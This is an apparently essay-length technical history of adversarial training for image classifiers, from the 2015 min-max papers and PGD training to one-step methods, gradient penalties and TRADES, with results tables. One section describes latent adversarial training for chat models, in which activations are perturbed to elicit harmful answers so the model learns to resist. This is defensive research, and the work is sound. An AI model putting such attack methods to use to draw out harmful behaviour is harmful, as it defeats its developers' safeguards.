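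They compared this to cryptography, which usually guarantees security only against attackers with realistic computing power. The comparison explains why a limited guarantee can still be worth having. But cryptographers typically base their guarantees on mathematical problems that people have long tried and failed to solve quickly, whereas the conjecture rested on a few months of experiments with two small image datasets.

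Mądry, Makelov and colleagues acknowledged the main limitation in *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, slides from a 2017 talk. They had checked the reliability of their attacks only from a first-order perspective, and much better attacks might exist that gradients cannot find.

Madry's group trained its MNIST network against max-norm changes but also tested it against Euclidean ones. The conference version of the paper reports good accuracy even against changes of Euclidean length 4.5, which is enough to turn 20 black pixels completely white. Later researchers found that tests with PGD had overestimated this robustness. An attack that uses only the network's decisions, not its gradients, fooled the network much more easily. Madry's group corrected the claim in the September 2019 revision.

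The cause was probably the network's first layer, which had learned to threshold the pixels. Suppose a unit outputs zero for any pixel value below 0.3. A max-norm attacker with a limit of 0.3 can't push a black pixel past that threshold, so the unit gives real protection. A Euclidean attacker can push a few pixels far past it, but the slope below the threshold is zero, so the attacker can't tell from the gradient that this would work. Gradient masking had therefore returned in a network trained with PGD, but only for a kind of attack the training didn't cover. The same thresholds may explain why the network's accuracy fell sharply once the max-norm limit rose slightly above 0.3.

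This result weakens the inference from "PGD fails" to "the network is robust", though it doesn't refute the conjecture, which concerns only attacks that use gradients. Madry's group had expected attackers with less information to be weaker, but here an attacker who saw only the network's predictions did better than one who knew every parameter.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The table gives the accuracy of the two main networks in the saddle-point paper. The Carlini–Wagner loss compares the network's score for the correct class directly with its scores for the wrong ones. In the last two rows, the attacker computes the changes on a different network and then applies them to the network being tested.

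| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the number of steps used in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| Strongest PGD from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |
| PGD from an ordinarily trained copy | not reported | 86.0% |

The strongest PGD attack on MNIST used 100 steps and 20 random restarts, and a digit counted as an error if any restart made the network misclassify it. Extra restarts therefore still found new errors, even though every run in the restart experiment had reached a similar loss. A small difference in loss can decide whether an image near the decision boundary is classified correctly.

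The last row helps in judging the 2015 evidence. Images that fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network barely affected the PGD-trained one, which classified 86.0% of them correctly, but its accuracy was 40 points lower under direct attack. Most of the robustness figures from Shaham's group come from the easier test, on images that fooled an ordinary network.

Madry's group also trained the same CIFAR-10 network in three ways.

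| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

This comparison is the best evidence for what the 2017 paper added. FGSM training and PGD training have the same objective, and here they used the same architecture and radius. Changing only the method for solving the inner problem raised robust accuracy from zero to 45.8%, so the objective alone could not have produced the result at this radius. Because FGSM-trained networks do better at smaller radii, the comparison doesn't show how much PGD would have improved on the 2015 networks.

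Training for robustness lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Robustness also required a large network, which Madry's group presented as a separate finding. A version of the CIFAR-10 network with layers a tenth as wide reached 43.7% accuracy under PGD, and very small MNIST networks trained with PGD gave the same answer for every image.

The conference version adds that both main networks reached 100% accuracy under PGD on their own training images. On CIFAR-10, the attack and the parameter updates had therefore worked on the training set, but more than half of that robustness didn't carry over to new images. A better solver for the inner problem would not have closed this gap by itself.

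On MNIST, an ordinary network that rounds every pixel to black or white is about as robust as the adversarially trained one at the same radius. Tramèr and colleagues suggested that this peculiarity of MNIST may explain why success there was hard to repeat on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has no such simple fix, so 45.8% on CIFAR-10 is stronger evidence for the method than 89.3% on MNIST.

### The public challenges and later tests

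By 2017, attackers had broken most of the earlier defences, so researchers had good reason to distrust new ones. Madry's group responded by inviting attacks on their own networks, writing in their slides, "Break our model, because we couldn't". They published their code and set up challenges for MNIST and CIFAR-10, at first for attackers without access to the networks' parameters.

By the time of the conference version, the MNIST challenge had drawn about fifteen submissions. The best attack lowered accuracy to roughly 93%, slightly below the 95% that Madry's group had measured with their own transferred attacks. No attack had lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy below the group's own 64%. A few months of submissions can't establish that a network is secure, but many defences of the period had been broken sooner.

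The same version cites a check that does not depend on an attacker's skill. Carlini and three co-workers had used formal verification to find the exact smallest change that fools a network, and found that PGD training reliably increased robustness to max-norm attacks of any kind. Such verification was possible only for very small networks.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran a broader test in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examining nine defences from that year's ICLR, which had also accepted the saddle-point paper. All nine were claimed, without mathematical proof, to be robust against attackers who know the whole network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking. New attacks designed to get around the masking defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

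PGD training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking. Athalye and colleagues could fool the network on some images, but they could not push its accuracy below what Madry's group had claimed. After that, researchers looking for a defence that worked had few other places to start. *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, also from 2018, credits Madry's group with "the first positive answer" to whether anyone could build a robust model.

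Later defences often fared no better than the seven. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, including Madry, defeated thirteen defences recently published at leading conferences, even though the designers had tried to test them against attacks adapted to each defence.

AutoAttack lowers the original CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to about 44%, less than two points below the 2017 figure. But the claim about Euclidean attacks on MNIST failed. For that claim, Madry's group had relied on PGD outside the conditions they trained for.

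### How the paper treats its predecessors

Madry's group described the 2015 work differently in different versions. The 2019 revision of the preprint says that Huang's and Shaham's groups had considered "a version of the min-max optimization problem" and lists three differences:

- The 2015 authors thought the inner maximization could be difficult to solve, while Madry's group found that PGD with random restarts often reaches solutions of similar quality.
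- The 2015 authors trained against one-step attacks, while Madry's group used many steps.
- Shaham's group tested their networks only with FGSM, which is not a reliable test. As evidence, Madry's group pointed to the impossible 70% accuracy reported at ε = 0.7.

The point about one-step attacks is correct. The point about difficulty is fair, although it leaves out that Shaham's group had suggested PGD. The criticism of the tests is right about the curves Shaham's group obtained by attacking each network directly, but it is a little too broad, because the group had also used one-step attacks in two other norms. It doesn't apply in the same form to Huang's group, who attacked every network with three methods, although all three were one-step.

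This preprint does not cite Lyu's group. The conference version cites all three 2015 papers and gives them more credit, describing them as the first works, to the authors' knowledge, to state the min-max problem explicitly for adversarial examples. It also criticizes all three for using "very weak adversaries" that leave a network open to iterative attacks. The 2017 slides cite only Huang's and Shaham's groups beside the formula, so Madry's group may have learned of Lyu's paper later and never added it to the preprint.

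In both versions, the acknowledgement comes near the end, in the related-work section. When Madry's group introduced the formula, they traced it to robust optimization and to Abraham Wald, and mentioned none of the 2015 papers. They did not claim to have invented it, but someone who read only the opening pages could easily have thought they were the first to apply it to neural networks.

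## Which of the 2015 ideas came back?

PGD training worked but was slow, so researchers returned to faster methods much like those of 2015. One-step training has been the most successful of these. By late 2026, its best version matched PGD training on three standard image benchmarks with about half the compute. A penalty on the input gradient comes within five points of PGD training on ImageNet. The label-free objective returned in TRADES, a widely used method, and hidden-layer perturbation returned in language-model training.

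### One-step training with a random start

FGSM training had no robustness to PGD at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, and most researchers had dismissed it. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, repaired it with a random starting point and a slightly longer step. On the 0–255 pixel scale, their algorithm is:

1. Change every pixel value by a random amount between −8 and 8.
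2. Compute the input gradient there, and move every value by 10 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Cut any total change larger than 8 back to 8.
4. Update the parameters on the resulting image.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. The attack is PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
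| Random start, step of 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that their method was as effective as PGD training. It matched the 45.8% that Madry's group had reported, but PGD training with the same modern recipe was 4.6 points better. Most of the time saved came from changes other than the one-step attack. The original code from Madry's group took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. A different network, a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic cut that to 69 minutes while still using PGD, and the one-step attack then cut it to 12.

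One-step adversarial training did produce real robustness, at least at a small radius. For small MNIST networks, exact verification showed that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could fool the network trained with one-step attacks on 96.8% of digits, compared with 96.7% for a PGD-trained network.

Wong's group presented the method as a revival of Goodfellow's FGSM training and cited none of the three papers from November 2015. They credited the random start to Tramèr and colleagues, whose version either left a pixel unchanged or changed it by the full ε.

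### Why the random start helped

Wong's group thought the random start worked by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by running PGD training with every pixel's perturbation set to exactly +8 or −8 at the end of the attack. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety made no difference.

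They argued that the random start helps because it makes the total change to the image smaller. When the attack adds 10 to a pixel, a start above −2 takes it to the limit of 8, while a start between −8 and −2 leaves it between 2 and 8. The root-mean-square change is therefore about 7.1 instead of 8, and linearization is more accurate over a shorter distance. With a step of 16, every pixel reaches the limit wherever it started, which explains the zero in the table.

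Plain FGSM with a step of 7 and no random start reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. The random start also raised the largest radius at which one-step training worked only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero again.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong's group coined the term "catastrophic overfitting". In a run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, accuracy against PGD attacks fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around the 23rd pass, while accuracy against FGSM attacks rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

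They also measured the cosine of the angle between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse, so the gradient FGSM uses at the image no longer indicated the gradient's direction elsewhere in the ball.

Depth isn't necessary for this. The same collapse occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise, and setting it to zero brought the cosine back from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they could not find individual filters to blame, so they proposed a general remedy, GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

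Ω = 1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)), with η drawn at random from the ball

GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255. But it needs double backpropagation, which made training about three times slower than FGSM training and offset much of the time saved by using a one-step attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did cite one of the 2015 proposals. They credited the min-max formula to the 2018 journal version of the local-stability paper and to the saddle-point paper.

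### Newer remedies

Later researchers tried to get the same protection without the extra computation. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) noticed that a collapsed network resists FGSM at some step lengths but not others. For example, one trained at 8/255 could do well against steps of 6/255 and badly against steps of 2/255. They concluded that using a fixed step length was part of the problem and designed a method that adapts the step length.

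Let s be the slope of the loss along the attack direction at the starting point, and s′ the slope after a trial step of length α₀. If the slope changes at a steady rate, it reaches zero at

α∗ = α₀ / (1 − s′/s)

For the one-pixel loss 1 + δ − 5δ², a single step to the limit of 0.3 makes the image easier than the original, but the formula finds the true peak. The slope falls from 1 at zero to 0.5 at δ = 0.05, so the formula gives 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. If the slope does not fall, the method takes the longest step it allows.

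The slope s′ takes almost no extra computation, because the backward pass that updates the parameters can continue to the pixels. Teymourian and colleagues average the slope ratio over earlier batches to set the next step, then draw each pixel's step at random between zero and α∗.

On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, the method reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two earlier one-step methods reached 1.9% each. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it beat the better of the two by only 1.4 points. On CIFAR-10 it almost always chose the longest step, so the adaptation matters mainly on harder data. The comparison used one published setting for each competing method, and careful tuning might improve their results. But the group searched for better settings and found none that worked well on PathMNIST without hurting results elsewhere.

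Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied the network's weights instead of the attack. Pan saved an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches, together with a running average of its weights. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network stayed at 44–46% under PGD. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones removed about three quarters of the robustness but changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, so gradient descent on that loss did little to push the weights back.

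Pan's remedy is to check accuracy under PGD on held-out images after each pass and replace the weights with their running average if accuracy drops more than 8 points below its best. This isn't enough for plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift too. Pan therefore combined the remedy with a one-step method that penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images.

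The table gives Pan's reported accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. LIET is a 2025 method designed to remove label information from one-step training.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
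| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

PGD with averaged weights is the fairer comparison, because fast training protocols usually average weights too. Pan's method matches it on CIFAR-10 and is slightly ahead on the other two data sets. A run of Pan's method took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training.

The evidence for the reset is weaker than it looks in the table. The reset triggered in only one of four CIFAR-10 runs and never on the other data sets, although two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without it. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The method trains on one-step examples but still needs a multi-step attack to detect a collapse. Neither Pan nor Teymourian's group cites any of the three 2015 papers.

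### Gradient penalties

Lyu's group had derived a gradient penalty in 2015 but trained on perturbed images instead. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained with the penalty itself, using double backpropagation and the squared Euclidean norm. On MNIST and two other sets of small images, when the perturbations were large, their networks resisted FGSM examples made for other networks better than any alternative they tried. FGSM examples made for the penalized networks reduced their accuracy much more. The accuracy tests used one-step attacks, so they don't show how the networks would have fared against PGD.

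Ross and Doshi-Velez also asked 11 people to label altered images. People took 16.4% of the altered digits for the digit the attacker wanted when the attack targeted a penalized MNIST network, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network. This supports, on a small scale, the suggestion by Lyu's group that some adversarial changes are meaningful. Ross and Doshi-Velez cited Drucker and LeCun but none of the 2015 papers.

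Finlay and Oberman, who do cite Lyu's group, made the penalty practical for large networks in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*. They took a short step of length h along the normalized gradient d and measured how much the loss rose:

‖∇ₓL‖₂² ≈ [(L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h]²

Ordinary backpropagation can differentiate the right side with respect to the parameters, with d held fixed. Training on ImageNet took about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for an undefended network.

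On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, their best penalized network was 41.3% accurate under attack, and a network trained with seven-step PGD at that radius was 54.0% accurate. That 12.7-point gap is much larger than the advantage of about five points they described for adversarial training. At 2/255, the penalized network reached 81.5% and a PGD network trained for that radius reached 83.2%. One would expect this pattern from a linear approximation, because its error grows with the radius. The penalized network had better clean accuracy than the PGD network trained at 8/255, 91.0% against 83.7%, and trained in less than half the time.

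The best evidence for a penalty alone comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They penalized the sum of the absolute slopes, ‖∇ₓL‖₁, which Lyu's group had matched to FGSM, and they cite that group's paper. They trained a Swin Transformer, an image classifier that processes pictures in patches, and used no perturbed images. The table compares this network on ImageNet with the same kind of network trained on three-step PGD examples.

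| Test | Gradient penalty | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 66.2% | 67.4% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 51.6% | 56.1% |
| Time per batch | 1.85 seconds | 2.94 seconds |

The penalty reached 92% of the PGD network's robust accuracy at 4/255 in 63% of the training time. The comparison at smaller radii is slightly biased toward the penalty, because the PGD network was trained for 4/255 and one trained for a smaller radius might have done better there.

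The result depended heavily on the network's activation function, the non-linear step in each layer. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an older design, with rectified linear units (ReLUs) and with GELU, a smooth alternative.

| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Penalty, GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| PGD training, ReLU | 59.5% | 31.6% |
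| PGD training, GELU | 59.3% | 32.6% |

A ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1. A tiny change to the parameters usually leaves every slope unchanged, so the derivative of the penalty misses the jumps that occur when units switch on or off. A GELU's slope changes gradually, and the derivative includes that change. Finlay and Oberman still got useful results with ReLUs, perhaps because their short step could cross some of the jumps.

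The slopes in the 2015 networks could jump in the same way, so Lyu's group might have found it hard to train with the exact penalty at a useful strength, even with enough computing power. Rodríguez-Muñoz's group also needed an adaptive optimizer and a very low initial learning rate to keep training stable.

### Penalties on curvature and non-linearity

A gradient penalty depends only on the slope of the loss at the image, so it doesn't account for the error of the linear approximation elsewhere in the ball. Several groups have instead penalized that error or the curvature that causes it.

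In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved around each image. They then tried to reduce the curvature directly by penalizing the change in the input gradient over a short step in the FGSM direction. They reported robustness similar to that of adversarial training.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) penalizes the gap between the loss and its linear prediction:

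|L(x + δ) − L(x) − ⟨∇ₓL(x), δ⟩|

An iterative search finds the δ in the ball where this gap is largest. The paper reports then state-of-the-art robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and training five times faster than regular adversarial training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, however, judged that the search makes the method require almost as much computation as PGD training. They also judged that methods that replace adversarial training with a penalty had not produced higher robustness than the standard method.

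*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds the same gap to one-step training for a different purpose, to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

### From virtual adversarial training to TRADES

Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato's group posted a few months before the November papers, looks for the change to an image that most alters the network's own prediction. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, which has nearly the same objective. As before, y is the correct label, p and p̃ are the predictions on the clean and changed images, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

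| | Virtual adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | D(y‖p) + λ max D(p‖p̃) | D(y‖p) + β max D(p‖p̃) |
| Search for the change | One round of power iteration | Several PGD steps |
| Usual limit on the change | Euclidean norm | Max norm |
| Main purpose | Better accuracy, including from unlabelled images | A balance between clean and robust accuracy |

The formulas differ only in the name of the weight, so TRADES mainly changed the search and the purpose. Some authors write the divergence in reverse, as D(p̃‖p), which makes little difference for small changes. The divergence has zero gradient at the clean image, so the PGD search has to start from a slightly altered copy.

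TRADES reached this objective by a different argument. It splits the robust error, the share of images that an adversary can make the network misclassify, into two parts. The natural error is the share that the network gets wrong without any change. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across a decision boundary. For the CIFAR-10 network in the saddle-point paper, the natural error was 12.7%, and the boundary error was 41.5% under the strongest PGD attack reported there. The clean loss in TRADES controls the natural error, and the divergence controls the boundary error.

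The weight β then sets how much clean accuracy to give up. Suppose there are two classes, and the worst change lowers the probability of the correct class as follows.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on the clean image | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Probability after the worst change | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Worst-case loss, as in the 2015 formula | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| TRADES loss with β = 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.313 |
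| TRADES loss with β = 2 | 0.558 | 0.387 |

The 2015 formula gives the networks the same score because it leaves out the loss on the clean image. The TRADES loss is lower for network A when β is small and lower for network B, whose prediction moves less, when β is large.

TRADES won the final round of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, and Teymourian's group still used it in 2026 as an upper bound for one-step methods. The older use of the divergence, on images without labels, has also come back. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version of TRADES that also trains on unlabelled images, using labels from an ordinarily trained network. However, *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that TRADES training can be unstable and that test results can overstate the method's robustness.

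### Hidden-layer perturbation in language models

Huang's group had also let the adversary change the output of a hidden layer, with mostly poor results on images. The idea suits language models better. An attacker can't change a word slightly, as it can a pixel's brightness, so it can't simply follow a gradient through the space of possible texts. But the model turns each word piece into a list of continuous numbers, called an embedding, and later layers turn the embeddings into further lists, called latent activations. The attacker can change any of these numbers with a gradient step.

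In 2016, Takeru Miyato and co-workers perturbed the embeddings of text classifiers. They rescaled the embeddings to a standard size so that the network could not enlarge them to make the perturbations insignificant. The hidden-layer method of 2015 had not prevented this. In 2024, Sophie Xhonneux and co-workers trained chat models against embedding perturbations and found that this also made the models more resistant to attacks that use real text.

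*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) moves the attack to later layers. It splits the model into a lower part f, which turns a text into latent activations, and an upper part g, which turns those activations into a prediction. With a norm limit on the change, the general objective is

min_θ Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

This is the 2015 hidden-layer formula, with f in place of N_rep and g in place of N_cal. The match doesn't show that one came from the other, since splitting a network into two parts is an obvious way to describe such an attack.

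The 2024 method adds a harmful answer as the adversary's target. Each training example has a prompt, a harmless answer and a harmful one. The adversary looks for a change to the activations that makes the harmful answer more likely, and training then teaches the model to give the harmless answer despite that change. To limit side effects, the method can mix in ordinary training on harmless data, or penalize changes to the model's original predictions on that data.

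The old difficulty with the radius remains, because a limit on hidden changes doesn't correspond to any known set of prompts. Robustness to the hidden attack therefore can't guarantee that a model will resist a particular text. This matters less than it did for images, since language-model developers may want to suppress a harmful behaviour without knowing which prompts will trigger it. They still have to test the result with real prompts.

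## Why did the 2015 papers not change practice?

The best-supported explanation is that the tests used in 2015 were too weak to give anyone a reason to change. Goodfellow's FGSM training already looked effective against one-step attacks, so a stronger search for the worst perturbation would have seemed to add little. The extra computation, publication history and a lack of demand explain part of the delay, but each explains less than the weak tests do.

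### How much notice the papers received

The university record for the paper by Lyu and colleagues lists 141 citations in Scopus, a large index of scholarly publications. The total doesn't separate citations before June 2017 from later ones, so it can't show how quickly researchers took up the paper. Accounts of the methods researchers used at the time are more informative.

Madry's group wrote in the 2017 saddle-point paper, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, that defenders often added FGSM examples to their training data, as Goodfellow had. Kurakin's group had trained on a similar mixture of clean and perturbed images in 2016. In *Unifying adversarial training algorithms with data gradient regularization*, the journal version of their DataGrad paper, Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2017) listed four kinds of earlier proposals: changing the gradient directly, mixing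 clean and adversarial examples, adding contractive penalties, and approximately optimizing an objective with a constrained adversary. The last matches the 2015 formula, so the idea had some readers before the saddle-point paper, but it was one option among several.

Later researchers who penalize the input gradient often cite Lyu's group, and Lyu gave an invited talk on the 2015 paper in December 2024. One-step training is closest to what all three groups ran, but researchers who work on it often cite none of them and usually trace the method to Goodfellow's FGSM.

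### The defences that failed in 2016 and 2017

In November 2015, the same month as the three papers, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues posted a rival defence called defensive distillation. They reported that it cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%, and it needed no adversarial examples during training. They published it at a leading security conference in 2016. Anyone choosing a defence that year could easily have preferred it to the strong-adversary method, which still failed against about one attack in seven on a two-layer MNIST network.

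Defensive distillation changes the softmax, the last step of the network, which turns the class scores zₖ into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The number T is called the temperature, and a high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100, and then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. The defender sets T back to 1 when using the second network.

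Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one leads by 200 points. At T = 100 the wrong class has a probability of 12%. At T = 1 its probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is then also zero, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged because the sign of zero is zero.

This is gradient masking, and an attacker can undo it by dividing the scores by 100 before computing the gradient. In July 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that distilled networks were no more resistant to targeted attacks than ordinary ones. That same month, Papernot and Patrick McDaniel posted further evidence for the defence, including its success against FGSM. In August, Carlini and Wagner presented stronger attacks that fooled distilled networks almost every time.

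Other researchers tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Some trained a second network to recognize altered images, and others looked for unusual statistics in the pixels or the hidden layers. In May 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated ten such methods, mainly by changing the loss function so that the attack searched for images that fooled both the classifier and the detector.

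Feature squeezing, posted in April 2017, reduces an image's colour depth or smooths it, and flags the image if the prediction changes much. Warren He and colleagues showed in June, within days of the saddle-point paper, that an attack could evade it.

Madry's group named all three approaches in their introduction and objected that none came with a clear account of which attacks it would stop. The min-max formula avoids this problem because it defines the allowed changes in advance. The failures of the three approaches therefore gave researchers a reason to use the formula in 2017 that they did not have in 2015.

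Researchers were also less concerned about attackers in 2015. Lyu and colleagues thought the danger was overstated, and Shaham and colleagues gave much of their attention to accuracy on clean images. By 2017, Madry's group could open their paper with the examples of self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection, and cite a 2016 attack in which people fooled face-recognition systems by wearing specially printed glasses.

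It is reasonable to infer that these events increased demand for a reliable defence, but this doesn't explain the whole delay. Carlini and Wagner broke distillation eleven months before the saddle-point paper, and researchers who then turned to adversarial training, such as Kurakin's group, still began with one-step attacks.

### A new formula for a familiar algorithm

All three groups said that the max-norm version of their method used Goodfellow's FGSM perturbation. Huang and colleagues called it "exactly the method suggested" by Goodfellow's group, and Lyu and colleagues presented FGSM as a special case in their abstract. The groups meant this to show that their frameworks were general, but a practitioner could just as well have concluded that there was nothing new to implement.

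The remaining differences required small code changes. Someone already using Goodfellow's mixed loss could drop the clean images, change the norm, or do both. Neither change would save time, since both methods need one forward and backward pass on the clean image and another on the perturbed one. Goodfellow's method needs no third pass because the pass on the clean image can supply both the input gradient and the clean part of the parameter update.

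The measured benefit was also small on the harder data set, CIFAR-10. In the final version of the strong-adversary paper, Huang and colleagues compared the methods with batch normalization. Under their strongest attack, Goodfellow's method reached 75.4% accuracy and theirs reached 75.9%. With 10,000 test images, chance alone typically moves an accuracy of that size by about 0.4 points, so the result gave users of batch normalization almost no reason to switch.

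This explanation is well documented, because the equivalence is in the papers and later researchers credit Goodfellow. We don't know how many readers put the papers aside for that reason. The explanation also covers only why people didn't adopt the 2015 algorithms. It doesn't explain why, although the formula left room for a better inner search, nobody published a successful one for nineteen months.

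### An inner problem that nobody tried to solve

All three groups considered the inner problem too hard to solve exactly, and Shaham and colleagues added that running a full optimization at every update would be impractical.

These points don't rule out a search of moderate length. An attack can be useful for training without a guarantee, and a search of several steps takes less computation than a full optimization. None of the three papers reports how much the loss rises after two, five or twenty steps, although measuring this would have required only a few images and one trained network.

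The literature they cited offered some encouragement. Huang and colleagues mentioned an October 2015 study by Tabacof and Valle, which found that adversarial images fill large "pockets" of the space of possible images. A search should find a large pocket more easily than an isolated point. Shaham and colleagues related their algorithm to a 2009 method by Mutapcic and Boyd for robust convex problems, which alternates between improving the solution and calling a "pessimizing oracle", a routine that looks for the worst data. The neural-network version replaces the oracle with a single gradient step, so it would have been natural to ask how well that step finds the worst data.

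The papers document the belief that the problem was hard. We can only infer that this belief kept the authors from testing longer searches, and they may have had other priorities. But the belief clearly influenced later work, because Madry's group designed their restart experiment to test it.

### Tests that favoured the wrong network

A longer search for adversarial examples during training would have been hard to justify with the tests used in 2015. In the saddle-point paper's CIFAR-10 results, the FGSM-trained network beat the PGD-trained one both under FGSM and on clean images. A researcher with only those two measurements would have concluded that training with seven steps of PGD was slower and produced a worse network.

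Only the PGD test reverses the ranking. A careful researcher might have become suspicious when accuracy under attack exceeded clean accuracy, as Kurakin's group did in 2016. At the smaller radii that Huang's group used, though, this warning might not have appeared. One-step and multi-step training would probably have looked similar there, which would also have discouraged the extra work of multi-step training.

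Stronger attacks were available. Szegedy's group had used an iterative optimizer to find adversarial examples in 2013, and Shaham and colleagues gave the formula for that attack in their review of earlier work. DeepFool, an attack that also appeared in November 2015, repeats a linearized step until the label changes. Huang and colleagues used much the same step in their class-probability attack, but only once per image.

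A stronger test would not have needed much compute either. Running a 20-step attack on 10,000 test images takes 200,000 forward and backward passes, while one-step adversarial training takes 100,000 per epoch of 50,000 training images. The test would therefore have taken about as much compute as two of the dozens of epochs that such networks usually need.

Readers also had a published reason to doubt adversarial training. Shaham and colleagues cited July 2015 work by Kereliuk and co-workers, who had trained music classifiers on adversarial examples and found that the classifiers did not become more resistant. That result might have been peculiar to audio, but it showed that success on small images would not necessarily carry over.

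Weak testing explains why practice did not change before late 2016 better than it explains the months that followed. In November 2016, Kurakin's group published ImageNet tests showing that one-step training was weak, but the group had also tried iterative training, the eventual solution, without success. In May 2017, Tramèr's group responded to gradient masking by training on adversarial examples made for other networks. Madry's group wrote that PGD could still reliably fool networks trained that way.

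So for those last seven months, practice did not change because no one had shown that multi-step training could work. No experiment from the period showed why Madry's group succeeded at this when Kurakin's had not.

### Computing power and network size

The computing time needed for multi-step training was an obstacle. Huang and colleagues had a stronger attack than the one they trained with, but wrote that they left it out of training "due to time limit". They also thanked Mu Li, a developer of the software they used, for access to a machine with GPUs.

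But seven-step PGD would have needed less computation than the attack Huang's group left out, with eight backward passes per CIFAR-10 image instead of eleven. So Huang's group had considered using more computation on the inner problem than Madry's group later used on CIFAR-10. The omitted attack would have used it to choose a better direction from one point, whereas PGD recomputes the gradient as the image changes.

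Madry's group did not have unlimited resources either. They too thanked a colleague, Wojciech Matusik, for the use of computing equipment.

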